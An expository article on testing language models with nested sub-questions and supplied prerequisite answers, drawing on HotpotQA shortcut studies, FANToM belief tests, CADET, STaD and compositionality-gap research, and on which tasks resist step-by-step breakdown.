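HotpotQA contains about 113,000 Wikipedia-based questions, written so that a reader has to combine facts from two paragraphs. The model receives those two paragraphs mixed with eight others. One question asks in what year Guns N' Roses performed a promo for a film in which Arnold Schwarzenegger plays a former New York police detective. The reader has to work out that the film is *End of Days*, then find the year, 1999.

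In *Do Multi-Hop Question Answering Systems Know How...*, Tang, Ng and Tung (2020) split such questions into their two steps. A program proposed the sub-questions and answers, and people checked and corrected 1,000 of them. The researchers then tested three leading systems of the time on the full questions and on each step. On the example, one system correctly answered 1999 but named the film as *True Lies*.

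The systems failed at least one step on 50–60% of the questions they answered correctly. The next table shows this figure and others calculated from the published counts of each pattern of right and wrong answers.

| | DFGN | DecompRC | CogQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one step failed, exact marking | 60% | 50% | 50% |
| At least one step failed, lenient marking | 49% | 38% | 39% |
| First step failed, lenient marking | 32% | 27% | 30% |
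| First step failed when the full answer was wrong, lenient marking | 44% | 34% | 40% |

The first three rows cover only questions that the system answered correctly. Exact marking rejected answers such as "1986 to 2013" where the key said "from 1986 to 2013". Lenient marking, which accepts answers that largely overlap with the key, removed more than ten points, so some of the violations were grading errors.

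The second step also makes a poor prerequisite, because its answer is the answer to the full question. A system that answers the long question with 1999 but gives a different answer to "What year did Guns N Roses perform a promo for End of Days?" is sensitive to wording, not missing a fact. The third row therefore leaves this step out, and the share of violations falls to about 30%.

The remaining cases look like real shortcuts. The systems failed the first step almost as often when their full answer was right as when it was wrong, so finding the film seems to have contributed little to finding the year. Tang and colleagues noticed that the words of the second sub-question often resembled the words around the answer, so a system could look for a year near "Guns N' Roses" and ignore Schwarzenegger.

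A person in a hurry would also skip the film if only one paragraph mentioned the band. *Generating Followup Questions for Interpretable Multi-hop Question Answering* (2020) cites an earlier finding that only 27% of the questions required multi-step reasoning. The rest did not, because the other evidence was unnecessary or the extra paragraphs were too weak to mislead. Tang and colleagues had their checkers remove such questions, but the checkers saw only the two relevant paragraphs, so they couldn't judge how easily the other eight would mislead someone.

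### Disconnected reasoning

A tester can remove the facts that the steps depend on instead of asking about the steps. Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2020) developed this method in *Is Multihop QA in DIRE Condition?* to measure what they call disconnected reasoning. A system's reasoning is disconnected if it can produce its answer by combining results it gets separately from different parts of the text, none of which contains all the facts it needs.

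One example is the question of which country became independent when the Cold War began. A careful reader finds that the Cold War began in 1947, then looks for a country that became independent that year and finds India. But if only one sentence in the passage gives the date of a country's independence, a system can answer "India" without knowing when the Cold War began.

For a question that needs two facts, the test works as follows.

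1. Remove the first fact and record the system's answer and its confidence.
2. Put it back, remove the second fact, and record the same.
3. Take the more confident of the two answers.
4. If this answer is right, and the system also answered the full question correctly, count the success as disconnected.

The researchers applied this to XLNet, then a recent large language model, and to a much simpler baseline. On HotpotQA, XLNet scored 71.9 out of 100 for how well the words of its answers matched the key. Only 17.5 of those points required it to connect facts, roughly the same as the baseline. On a stricter score that also required the right supporting paragraphs, XLNet beat the baseline by 14 points, but only 3 of those came from connecting facts. Most of the apparent progress was therefore in disconnected reasoning.

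As a check, they trained a version of XLNet that could read only one paragraph at a time. It scored nearly the same whether or not the facts were removed, as expected, since it could not connect them.

The method becomes more lenient as the chain gets longer. The researchers count a success as disconnected if any way of splitting the facts into two groups gives the right answer. A question that needs *n* facts has 2ⁿ⁻¹ − 1 such splits, which is one for two facts but seven for four, so a system has more chances to be right by luck.

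Trivedi and colleagues also concede that the test is unfair to a model that already knows the missing fact. This matters much more for today's large models. A model that knows who directed *Jaws* can correctly connect the director to his birthplace even after the tester deletes his name. Testers can avoid this problem by using invented people and films.

The researchers addressed this by asking models whether the text contained enough information to answer the question. Each question came in three versions, one complete and two with a fact missing, and a model got credit only if it correctly judged all three. This lowered the answer score XLNet could reach through disconnected reasoning from 59.8 to 40.7. Asking a model to identify its evidence gives less protection against disconnected reasoning. After training on the split texts, XLNet could identify the supporting paragraphs with a score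 of up to 91.2 without receiving them together.

When a model answers the target question correctly but fails a sub-question, the tester can delete the fact that the sub-question tests and ask the target question again. If the model then gets the target question wrong, it was probably using the fact, and the sub-question is flawed. If it still gets the target question right, it used a shortcut, another route or its own knowledge.

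### The written steps of reasoning models

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, so researchers can check those steps for mistakes. Yadav, Nalawade and colleagues did this for six models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, in *Hop, Skip, and Overthink* (2025). People annotated 1,080 responses to questions from HotpotQA and two similar benchmarks, noting which documents the model used and whether each step was right.

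Across all three benchmarks, correct answers came mostly from fully correct steps, so the shortcuts of the 2020 systems don't seem typical of these models. On the easiest benchmark, 2WikiMultiHopQA, most models took exactly the right steps about 80% of the time and got nearly every answer right. On MuSiQue, whose questions are designed to resist shortcuts, the larger models took exactly the right steps in only 45–65% of cases but still answered fairly accurately. DeepSeek-R1 had the widest gap, with very accurate answers but much less accurate steps.

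Many of these mismatches aren't violations. A response counted as fully correct only if it had the expected number of steps, and the most common fault was having too many. A model that finds the film and the year and then checks an irrelevant paragraph can still do the prerequisite steps. Written steps also don't always reflect how a model reached its answer, which is a reason to ask the sub-questions as well.

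### FANToM

*FANToM*, a 2023 benchmark by Kim and colleagues, extends the idea of control questions from the false-belief test. It has 256 invented conversations in which people leave and come back. In one, Kailey goes to get coffee, and while she is away Linda tells David and Sally that her dog is a golden retriever. The model gets six types of question about each fact that someone misses in this way.

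| Type | Example |
|---|---|
| Belief, free answer | What breed would Kailey think Linda's dog is? |
| Belief, two options | The same question, with a choice between "a golden retriever" and "Kailey does not know" |
| Answerability, list | Who knows the correct answer to "What breed is Linda's dog?" |
| Answerability, yes or no | Does David know the correct answer? |
| Information access, list | Linda has a golden retriever. Who knows this? |
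| Information access, yes or no | Does Sally know this? |

The researchers say all six require the same reasoning about who is aware of the information, and they treat the list questions as prerequisites for the two-option belief question. The next table shows results for GPT-4 in June 2023, told to think step by step, and for Flan-T5-XL, a small model they trained on other conversations from the benchmark.

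| Score (%) | People | GPT-4 | Flan-T5-XL, trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief, two options | 93.8 | 80.6 | 93.4 |
| Answerability, list | 90.6 | 51.1 | 78.7 |
| Information access, list | 90.6 | 63.6 | 75.0 |
| Answerability, yes or no | – | 88.5 | 86.7 |
| Information access, yes or no | – | 92.1 | 86.2 |
| All correct, without the free answer | 87.5 | 26.6 | 53.7 |
| All correct, all six types | – | 18.4 | 26.5 |

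The comparison with people is imperfect. Eleven students answered 32 sets between them and got 28 right (87.5%), so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 72% to 95%. They answered only the two-option and list questions, while the models also had to get the yes-or-no questions right. GPT-4's score was also unstable, as the same version scored 14.8% in October.

### Illusory success or a wrongly ordered test

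Both models did worse on the list questions than on the belief question that supposedly depends on them. Kim and colleagues call this *illusory* theory of mind, in which a model answers some questions correctly but fails others that need the same reasoning. On this interpretation, GPT-4 often identified Kailey's belief correctly without working out who heard Linda.

The other interpretation is that the test has the levels in the wrong order. To say what Kailey believes, a solver has to know whether Kailey heard about the dog, but not whether David and Sally did. The list questions cover every character and allow no partial credit. The benchmark has just under four yes-or-no questions per fact, one for each character. If GPT-4 had an independent 88.5% chance of judging each character correctly, it would get the whole answerability list right about 63% of the time, and the same calculation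 for information access gives about 73%. These are rough estimates, because the yes-or-no scores aren't simple accuracies, but they explain much of the drop to 51.1% and 63.6%.

Guessing also makes the belief question look easier. A model that could work out the answer on 61% of items and guessed at random on the rest would score 80.6%, and 61% is close to GPT-4's list scores. When the prerequisites were yes-or-no questions, GPT-4 scored higher on them than on the belief question, as a nested test requires.

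Still, the belief question has a weakness that supports the first interpretation. Under the benchmark's scoring rule, the right option is always the one based only on what the character heard, so a model can answer correctly by always assuming that the person who left missed the information. The wrong option also tends to share more words with the conversation. The researchers did this to catch models that match words, but a trained model could learn to pick the option with less overlap. Flan-T5-XL, which matched people on the belief question but fell well behind them on the lists, may have learned one of these rules.

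Both interpretations are therefore partly right. A tester can fix both problems by asking the sub-question only about the character in the target question and by including characters who stayed. For a question about David, the right answer is that he thinks the dog is a golden retriever.

### Later results on belief tests

Questions about characters who know the truth have since exposed a bias in some reasoning models. In *Hypothesis-Driven Theory-of-Mind Reasoning for Large Language Models*, Kim, Sclar and colleagues (2025) tested several models on reworded stories like the one about Sally and Anne. The character's belief about where the object is is false in some stories and true in others.

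| Model | False belief | True belief |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 38.5% | 80.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 77.0% | 59.5% |
| o1, high effort | 97.0% | 49.0% |
| o3-mini, high effort | 99.5% | 28.5% |

If the test had contained only false-belief stories, o3-mini would have looked almost perfect. Its low score on the true-belief stories suggests that it tended to assume the character was mistaken, while GPT-4o tended towards the opposite error. The true-belief questions were answerable, since GPT-4o scored 84.5% and 67.5% on them when a program made it track several hypotheses about what each character was thinking.

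The same paper reports all-correct scores on 64 *FANToM* conversations. GPT-4o scored 11.1%, or 40.7% when told to think step by step. o1 at high effort and DeepSeek-R1 both scored 37.9%, and o3-mini scored 1.9%. With so few conversations, the margin of error on the higher scores is more than ten points either way.

*ABACUS* (October 2026) used pairs of *FANToM* questions about the same person. A reasoning model from the Kimi family got both belief questions right for 70% of pairs, but it got both information-access questions right for only about half, and the same was true of the answerability questions. It got all six answers right for 35%. This figure can't be compared with the earlier ones because it isn't the benchmark's official all-correct score.

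If the model got 70 of 100 belief pairs right and 50 of the access pairs, at least 20 of the correct belief pairs had a failed prerequisite. List questions can't explain this, because each sub-question here concerned one person. However, a model that always gave the same answer would fail the access pairs, since each contained one fact the person knew and one they didn't. Always assuming the person didn't know could still help with both belief questions.

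*Mind the Perspective* (2026) uses only the benchmark's two-option belief questions, on which random guessing scores 50%. A high score on these questions does not show whether the model could also answer the ones about who knew what.

### What a belief test requires

Researchers disagree about whether success on such tests requires a model to track what each character believes. In *Do Theory of Mind Benchmarks Need Explicit Human-like Reasoning in Language Models?*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained small models on 3,200 belief questions up to the third order (what one character thinks a second thinks a third thinks), then tested them on fourth-order questions.

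The smallest model, with half a billion parameters, initially got 24% right. Training on answers alone raised its score to 88%. GPT-4o, without this training, got 46%. When the researchers rewarded models for right answers and for writing out their reasoning, the smaller ones improved but almost stopped reasoning. One model's responses became 88% shorter while its accuracy on a related test rose from 41% to 79%.

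Lu and colleagues conclude that models may be able to pass these tests with rules that suit how the stories are built. This is plausible because much of the training data came from the same program as the fourth-order questions. But a short response doesn't prove that the model failed to track beliefs, since it could track them without writing them down.

Bawatneh, Sapkota and colleagues (2026), in *OmniToM*, asked models to write out the beliefs of every character in 895 short stories. In some cases, a model answered every ordinary question about a story correctly but wrote that a character knew about an event that happened while that character was absent. Models also ranked differently on the two tasks. Gemma-3 27B came second at listing beliefs and last of nine on the ordinary questions.

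These sub-task scores depend heavily on the grader. GPT-5 compared each model's list with a reference list written by another model. When the researchers replaced GPT-5 with Llama-3.3 70B, scores rose by 14 to 19 points, although the ranking changed little. GPT-5 agreed with human graders more often than Llama did, but only 88% of the time. A tester who finds a violation with this kind of free-form sub-task should have a person read the answer before attributing the violation to the model.

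De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026) take a more favourable view of reasoning models in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*. They argue that these models mainly find solutions more reliably, and haven't gained a new kind of reasoning about minds. On this view, all-correct scores exaggerate the weakness of older models, which often had the ability but applied it inconsistently.

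The failures on one of their tests are hard to explain as slips. Adu puts a flower on a chest and leaves the room. Lin moves it onto a suitcase, then leaves too. When Adu comes back, the flower is in plain view on the suitcase, so he should see it there. GPT-5, Claude, Grok 3 mini and DeepSeek-R1 all scored zero on stories of this kind. In its reasoning, Claude called the story a "classic false belief task" and concluded that Adu would look on the chest.

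The model could be taking a shortcut by recognising a familiar story and giving the familiar answer. De Haan and colleagues suggest instead that the question is harder than it seems, because the reader has to picture the room to realise that the flower is visible. Asking the sub-question "What can Adu see when he walks in?" could help to decide between the two. If the model says that he can see the flower on the suitcase but still says he will go to the chest, the explanation isn't a failure to picture the room.

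## Finding which level failed by supplying the lower answers

If a model fails a prerequisite, a wrong answer to the target question is ambiguous. Suppose a model wrongly answers both "Who directed *Jaws*?" and "In which city was the director of *Jaws* born?" It may be bad at finding birthplaces, or it may have found the birthplace of the wrong person.

Sometimes a wrong answer shows which step failed. If the model wrongly identifies a film's director as George Lucas and gives the director's birthplace as Modesto, it did the second step correctly, because Lucas was born there. Usually the answer isn't enough to identify the failed step. If two dice show four and six and the model gives their sum as nine, it may have misread a die or added wrongly.

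*LongDS-Bench* (2026), a test of AI agents that analyse data, calls an inherited mistake a cascade error. Its graders may use this label only if the current step contains no new mistake, the model used the faulty earlier result, and correcting that result would probably make the current answer right.

A tester can check the last condition by writing the correct lower answer into the prompt and asking the target question again. This is a *supplied prerequisite*. The tester can also supply a wrong answer to see whether the model relies on it.

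| Supplied answer | What happens to the target answer | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Changes from wrong to right | The model had inherited the lower error |
| Correct | Stays wrong | The model lacks the higher skill, or another prerequisite that the tester didn't supply |
| Wrong | Changes from right to wrong | The model relied on the supplied answer |
| Wrong | Stays right | The model rejected the supplied answer or didn't need it |

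It helps to supply a wrong lower answer that leads to a specific wrong final answer. If a picture shows six visible boxes and one hidden box, the prompt could say that five are visible. A model that then answers six has added correctly, but a grader who only checks for seven will mark it wrong.

Wrong answers to earlier steps can cause only a small part of the errors at a later step. *Omanic* (2026) found that on the fourth step of a chain, the error rate was 33.0% when models worked from their own earlier answers and 28.3% when they received the correct ones.

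### CADET

In September 2026, Hu and colleagues at Google DeepMind released CADET, a benchmark built around giving a model the answers to prerequisite steps. The researchers divided its 10 target tasks into 46 unit tasks with more than 33,000 questions. To add up the top faces of some dice, for example, a model has to find the dice, tell which face of each is on top and count its dots.

The researchers placed the lower questions and their answers before the target question. When the answers were correct, they also drew boxes or paths on the picture where useful. They picked most of the wrong answers at random from the possible answers, and kept wrong numbers close to the correct ones. For example, if the correct answer was five, the wrong answer differed from it by at most two.

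They define three measures of accuracy on a task.

- *Natural capability* is accuracy with nothing supplied.
- *Intrinsic capability* is accuracy with correct answers to all the prerequisites.
- *Resilience capability* is accuracy with wrong answers to all the prerequisites.

The table shows averages over 12 models for the 30 unit tasks that have prerequisites. "Cognitive" tasks, such as counting, arithmetic and explaining causes, use facts that the model has already extracted.

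| Kind of task | Nothing supplied | Correct answers | Wrong answers | Errors removed by correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | 0.59 | 0.80 | 0.45 | 50% |
| Spatial | 0.56 | 0.67 | 0.44 | 26% |
| Temporal | 0.46 | 0.61 | 0.41 | 29% |
| Cognitive | 0.41 | 0.72 | 0.45 | 53% |

Hu and colleagues calculate from rounded accuracies, so their figures differ slightly. They report that supplying the correct prerequisite answers removes 54% of cognitive errors, 25% of spatial errors and 28% of temporal errors.

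The models seem worst at cognitive tasks without supplied answers, but cognitive tasks come second when the answers are supplied, and the researchers conclude that the more persistent weaknesses are spatial and temporal. This conclusion depends on how much work remains after the answers are supplied. A model that is told the number of dots on each top face only has to add them, while one that is told where each camera points still has a lot to work out to put several views in order of time.

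The result also depends on whether the designer listed every prerequisite. If the list omits a step that a spatial task needs, errors in that step count against the model's "intrinsic" capability. Hu and colleagues don't claim that their lists are complete.

Comparisons between models are safer, because every model gets the same prerequisites. On cognitive tasks, GPT-5.4 scored 0.59 unaided and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.48, but both reached 0.84 when given the correct answers to the lower steps, so GPT-5.4's lead came from those steps. On temporal tasks, Qwen3.5-397B and Kimi K2.5 both scored 0.41 unaided. With the correct lower answers, Kimi rose to 0.59 but Qwen only to 0.48. Qwen therefore has more trouble than Kimi with the temporal tasks themselves, which can't be seen from their unaided scores.

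### Measuring one prerequisite at a time

CADET also has two scores for how much a single prerequisite matters.

The *sufficiency score* is the share of failures that disappear when the tester supplies only this prerequisite:

*S* = (accuracy with only this one supplied − accuracy with nothing supplied) / (1 − accuracy with nothing supplied)

The *necessity score* is the share of successes that disappear when the tester supplies every prerequisite except this one:

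*N* = (accuracy with all supplied − accuracy with all but this one supplied) / accuracy with all supplied

A negative result counts as zero. The researchers also calculate versions of both scores that involve wrong answers.

In the task about ordering camera views, supplying the answers about viewpoint raised accuracy from 0.27 to 0.65, so the sufficiency score is (0.65 − 0.27)/(1 − 0.27) ≈ 0.52. To illustrate the necessity score with invented figures, if accuracy were 0.80 with the answers to all five prerequisites and 0.60 without the viewpoint answers, the score would be (0.80 − 0.60)/0.80 = 0.25.

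Both scores are minimums because they use net changes. On 100 items, the rise from 27 to 65 right answers means that supplying the viewpoint answers corrected at least 38 of the 73 failures. If it also made 5 right answers wrong, it corrected 43.

Supplying the answer to the single most helpful prerequisite gave 84% of the improvement from supplying them all. That prerequisite was rarely the one on which models had the lowest accuracy. In the camera task, supplying the viewpoint helped most, although models did worst on a different sub-task. For a group of tasks with about five prerequisites each, the most helpful prerequisite gave 76% of the full improvement, while the one with the lowest accuracy gave only 36%. A tester therefore can't tell from the sub-task scores alone which lower step is holding a model back.

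The 84% is less surprising because prerequisites overlap. A model given the number of dots on each top face doesn't need to work out which face is on top. Choosing the best of several prerequisites after seeing the results also overstates its effect, since the eight tasks in this comparison have only 79 to 154 items each. A tester can avoid this by choosing the prerequisite using half of the items and measuring its effect on the other half.

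### Why wrong answers sometimes help

On perception and spatial tasks, supplying wrong prerequisite answers lowered the average accuracy of all 12 models. On cognitive tasks, 10 of the 12 did better with wrong prerequisite answers than with none. The cognitive result shows that a right target answer doesn't always require a right prerequisite answer, since otherwise supplying a wrong one could never raise accuracy.

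A likely reason is that each wrong answer came with its question, and the question hints at the method. Hu and colleagues tested this on two models by supplying the questions without answers.

| What the prompt contained | Accuracy, two models |
|---|---|
| Target question only | 0.53 |
| Lower questions without answers | 0.58 |
| Lower questions with correct answers | 0.71 |
| The same, with drawings on the picture | 0.74 |

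The questions helped much less than the correct answers did. But wrong answers had raised these two models' accuracy on cognitive tasks by only about 0.03, so the hint could explain all of that small gain. Of the 12 models, the four with the lowest unaided accuracy gained the most on cognitive tasks from wrong answers (0.06 to 0.12), perhaps because they most needed help with the method.

In one task, models must follow movement rules and name the action at each step. From about the fourteenth step on, supplying wrong earlier answers helped almost as much as supplying right ones, so the benefit can't have come from the answers being correct. When the answers are numbers, a wrong answer close to the truth may also be better than the model's own guess.

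This doesn't rule out gates in an ordinary nested test. When a model fails a prerequisite in that test, the mistake is its own, whereas a model given a wrong answer in the prompt can check the picture and reject it. If supplying a correct answer improves performance, part of the improvement may come from the lower-level question supplied with it, so testers should include a version with the questions alone. *Classroom Final Exam* (2026) made the same comparison on long science and mathematics problems. Supplying intermediate answers consistently helped more than supplying only the sub-questions, and the gains were largest in the middle of the solution.

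Supplying a wrong answer does much more harm than leaving one out when the other answers are right. In CADET's task about counting musical notes, leaving out one perception prerequisite while supplying the others correctly eliminated 4–16% of the successes, while replacing it with a wrong answer eliminated 27–73%.

*Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity* (2026) reports a similar difference for a small model, Gemma-4-E2B. The model still reached the right answer 78% of the time when the researchers deleted a value from the middle of its written reasoning, but only 23% of the time when they replaced the value with a wrong one. Across the experiment, the model flagged the wrong value in 34% of cases, although it could have checked the value against the problem.

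### Supplying the box counts

Rim and colleagues supplied correct intermediate counts to three models in their box-counting test.

| Model | Total right, unaided | Total right, with correct counts |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 17.7% | 80.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 14.8% | 79.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 14.1% | 76.6% |

With the counts supplied, the models had little left to do except add, so most of their unaided errors must arise before the addition.

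The remaining errors may come from the supplied answers rather than the models. The answer to the hidden-count question undercounts stacked hidden boxes, so if the researchers supplied that answer, a model that added perfectly would score 82.1%, only slightly more than Qwen did.

Supplying answers from lower in the hierarchy would be more informative. For example, a tester could give the model the numbers of columns and layers and ask for the visible count. Those numbers don't determine the visible count, so if the model did better with them, that would show they help with the work it still has to do.

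### Scaffolded task design

Writing the lower answers by hand takes a lot of work. *STaD*, short for scaffolded task design (An, Kadhe and colleagues, IBM Research, April 2026), uses a model to write them for existing benchmarks.

1. A "teacher" model divides a question into steps and answers each one.
2. It rewrites the question with the first step solved, then with the first two solved, and so on, always leaving the last step open.
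3. The researchers keep the question only if the teacher can solve every version.
4. The model under test answers the original question. If it fails, it gets the versions with solved steps.

The *minimum scaffolding level*, *k*, is the smallest number of solved steps the model can be given and still get the right answer. It is 0 if the model needs no help and −1 if it fails every version.

In one example, Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest for $2 each. The steps are 3 + 4 = 7 eggs used, 16 − 7 = 9 eggs left and 9 × $2 = $18 earned. A model has *k* = 2 if it fails the original question and still fails when told that Janet uses seven eggs, but succeeds when told that nine are left. An and colleagues conclude that such a model can multiply but can't subtract when it must then multiply.

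Of six small models tested, with 2 to 8 billion parameters, Qwen2.5-3B and Granite-3.3-8B both got about 32% of a set of date and time problems right. But on problems about finding meeting slots in overlapping free time, Qwen failed every version of 23% of the problems, compared with 8% for Granite. Models with the same overall score can therefore need different amounts of help.

Because the method supplies steps cumulatively, it can't show how much each one contributes. For instance, a model given the answer that nine eggs are left doesn't need the earlier answer, seven. CADET avoids this problem by also supplying each prerequisite separately.

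A model also gets several new attempts at each question it failed, and any success counts in the overall scaffolded score. Some successes could come from the new wording alone. An and colleagues checked this by replacing the supplied values with uninformative text, which lowered accuracy from 100% to about 12% across three models. New wording therefore explains only a small part of the improvement. The test can't rule out that the supplied values leak the answer, because removing a value that gave the answer away would cause the same drop. An and colleagues nonetheless take the drop as evidence against leakage.

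### When every part is right and the whole is wrong

A model can also answer every sub-question correctly and still fail the target. In 2022, Press and colleagues tested the GPT-3 family on questions that combined two facts about celebrities and other encyclopedic subjects. They defined the *compositionality gap* as the share of wrong final answers among questions where the model gets every sub-question right.

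Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, measured it for later models. In one of their tasks, the model must give the birth year of a book's author from the book's title. The table combines four tasks with 100 examples each.

| Model | Compositionality gap |
|---|---|
| Llama 3, 1 billion parameters | 72% |
| Llama 3, 405 billion parameters | 39% |
| GPT-4o | 49% |
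| o4-mini (reasoning model) | 18% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 41% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning model) | 31% |

The gap shrank as Llama models grew, but not between the 70-billion and 405-billion-parameter versions. The reasoning models did better than ordinary models of the same generation. They can write down the author before looking for the year, and so supply the prerequisite themselves. These models date from 2025 or earlier, so the figures don't show how large the gap is for the best models of late 2026.

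The gap persists in newer tests of models that answer without writing out their reasoning. In *Omanic*, when models got all of a question's single steps right, they answered the full question correctly only about 60% of the time. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested three small models on 20 two-step chains. The models got nearly every separate fact right but only 11 or 12 of the combined questions. They often stopped one step early, for example by answering "Denmark" when asked for the capital of Hamlet's country.

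*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) cites evidence from the internals of such models that their later layers often don't use the intermediate fact, even when the model has retrieved it correctly. Training also matters. In a controlled experiment in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (2026), a model could name a person's friend and give that friend's birthday, but for a held-out group of people it almost never correctly answered "What is the birthday of X's friend?"

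Both kinds of mismatch can occur in one test. In *Do Language Models Reason Across Languages?*, Meng, Mohammed and Monz (2026) gave models two documents, often in different languages, and asked questions that needed a fact from each. Gemma-3-27B got the first sub-question wrong for up to 33% of the questions it answered correctly, and got both sub-questions right for up to 18% of the questions it answered incorrectly.

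That 18% is a share of the wrong final answers, so it isn't comparable with the gaps in the table. Suppose a model gets both parts right on 800 of 1,000 items, and the final answer right on 600 of those 800. Its compositionality gap is 200/800, or 25%. If it gets 350 final answers wrong in all, the same 200 failures make up 57% of them.

A compositional failure shows that the target needs something beyond the listed parts, though it isn't a violation. Supplying the model's own correct answers to the easier steps can narrow down what is missing. If the model now succeeds, it can combine the facts but had failed to retrieve one or carry it forward. If it still fails, it has trouble combining them.

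Meng and colleagues tried a weaker form of help by giving the model the sub-questions in stages. On the items it had failed despite knowing both parts, its average score for matching the words of the right answer rose from 7% to 40%. Telling it to think step by step helped less. Some of the rise may have come from trying again, because the researchers had selected items that the model had just failed.

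### What supplied answers can't show

Supplying a lower answer sometimes gives away the target answer. CADET's maze task asks which exit the path leads to, and repeats the question from each of ten points along the way. The answer is the same at every point, so Hu and colleagues left out the text answers and instead drew the path up to that point on the picture. The drawn path made little difference until the last step before the exit. At that step, the line almost reaches the right exit, so a model may only need to see where it ends.

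Testers can look for such leaks by supplying the lower answers without the picture or passage. If the model still gets the target right, the supplied answers were enough by themselves, and the test shows only that the model can do the remaining step, which in the dice example is addition.

The tester also decides what counts as a prerequisite, but the model may normally solve the task another way. Khandelwal and Pavlick looked for the intermediate step inside a 3-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 by decoding its internal states into words. When the model translated the opposite of a word into Spanish, the English opposite appeared clearly along the way. When it gave the birth year of a film's director, they found no sign of the director's name, even on items where the model could name the director and got the year right. Their method may have missed the name, but the model may also have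 answered without using it. In that case, supplying the name would give the model a new way to answer instead of testing the one it used.

This problem remains when a model writes the steps. When An and colleagues repeated their analysis with a second teacher model, an average of 3.7 of the five most common sticking points were the same. They also dropped the questions that the teacher couldn't solve consistently, which left 773 of about 1,320 problems in a set of hard mathematics problems. They warn that the remaining problems may be easier than the full set.

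Random wrong answers are also limited because a model may reject an error it would never make itself. To study errors the model does make, a tester can supply the wrong answer it gave when asked the sub-question alone.

The number of runs per item grows with the number of prerequisites, *n*. Comparing the model's performance when given correct answers with its performance when given no help takes 2 + 2*n* runs, or 12 for five prerequisites. Including all of CADET's comparisons with wrong answers takes 3 + 6*n*, or 33.

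## Tasks that should not be layered

A task is only suitable for layering if it breaks into steps that anyone who can do the task properly could also do. Some tasks don't break up this way, and others do but take too much work to test step by step. In both cases a simpler design will work better, and the builder can usually tell before writing many questions.

### Several valid routes

Suppose the target task is to prove that *n*³ − *n* is divisible by 6 for every whole number *n*. A teacher might list three steps: factorise the expression into (*n* − 1)*n*(*n* + 1), notice that one of any three consecutive numbers is divisible by 3, and notice that at least one is even. A solver who can't factorise can instead check the six possible remainders when *n* is divided by 6. For remainders 0 to 5, the expression gives 0, 0, 6, 24, 60 and 120, which are all multiples of 6, so the proof is complete.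 If credit for the proof required passing the factorising step, this solver would get none.

Programming and chess problems can also be solved by different methods, so a sub-question may test a step that the solver doesn't need. To find out whether a list contains a number twice, one programmer might sort the list and compare neighbours, while another might read through it once, recording each number. A sub-question about the sorted list tests only the first method. A chess teacher might ask which piece is pinned before asking for the best move, but a program that searches through moves and replies can find that move without using the concept of a pin.

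In psychometrics, the study of mental measurement, two abilities are *compensatory* if one can make up for the lack of the other. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of recognising a person by face or by voice. A gate on one compensatory ability can reject many correct answers. If a solver can use the first route on 60% of items and the second on 50%, independently, it can do the target task on 80%. A gate on the first route gives it credit for only 60%, so it loses a quarter of its legitimate correct answers.

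A builder can recognise this case by asking several experts to solve a few items separately and comparing their working. If two sound solutions share no intermediate result, a gate has nothing to test. Agreement between the experts is weaker evidence that a step is necessary, because a model may use a method that none of them thought of.

Inspecting the model's work is better than layering these tasks. A proof checker can verify each line of a formal proof, whatever route the proof takes, and a tester can run a program on new inputs using hidden test cases. A single chess move is easy to guess, so the tester can also ask how the model would answer each of the opponent's best replies.

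### Work with no agreed steps

People who prove a theorem in different ways still agree on what counts as a proof, but they agree much less about what makes an essay good. Two experienced markers may both give an essay a B, one because the argument is original but badly organised, the other because it is clear but dull. If the tester uses one marker's comments as the answer key for the sub-questions, a gate will measure agreement with that marker.

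Negotiation is also hard to divide into steps. Suppose a seller would accept $4,000 for a car and the buyer would pay up to $5,000. The seller need not work out the buyer's limit to get a good deal, because asking for $5,500 and lowering the price slowly might get $4,900. The useful steps also depend on what the buyer does, so the tester can't list them beforehand.

A task builder can test a proposed breakdown by having two or three experts independently answer the overall question and the draft sub-questions. If the experts agree more on the overall answer than on the sub-questions, the overall answer doesn't depend on those sub-questions in the way a nested test requires.

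*Minimal pairs* suit this kind of work better. A minimal pair is two items that differ in one detail that should change the answer. For example, a tester could copy an essay and alter one paragraph so that its evidence contradicts its claim. The model marks each version in a separate conversation, and the altered one should get the lower mark. In the car sale, the tester could add a firm offer of $4,800 from another buyer, and the lowest price the seller accepts should rise to about that amount. The experts only have to agree on the direction of the change, which is much easier than agreeing on the steps.

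The tester should also make changes that shouldn't matter, such as giving the essay's author a different name. A model that lowers the mark after any change would pass the first check and fail this one. One pair is weak evidence, because random marks would put the two essays in the right order about half the time. They would put ten pairs in the right order about 1 time in 1,000. But even ten correct pairs would show only that the model lowers marks for the flaws the tester planted, not that its marks are sound in general.

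### An order of difficulty that holds for people

Builders sometimes order the levels by how hard people find them. *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024) shows why this is risky. The researchers tested 32 models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families on addition, anagrams, geography, science and tasks such as reformatting text. They rated each question's difficulty from 0 to 100, the percentage of people expected to fail it. They based the ratings on the number of carries for addition and the number of letters for anagrams.

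Accuracy fell as questions got harder for humans, with only one clear exception. But the models also made mistakes on the easiest questions, where no LLaMA model reached 60% accuracy. GPT-4 improved on its predecessor mainly on medium and hard questions, though it was almost perfect on the easier science questions. The researchers describe how a user who has seen a model add 50-digit numbers may be baffled when it fails "Add 3913 and 92", and more so when it then gets "3913 + 92 =" right.

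These results are dated. The newest models tested, GPT-4 and LLaMA-2, are from 2023, and the study left out models that use tools or more sophisticated reasoning methods. However, later work still finds that people and models have trouble with different questions.

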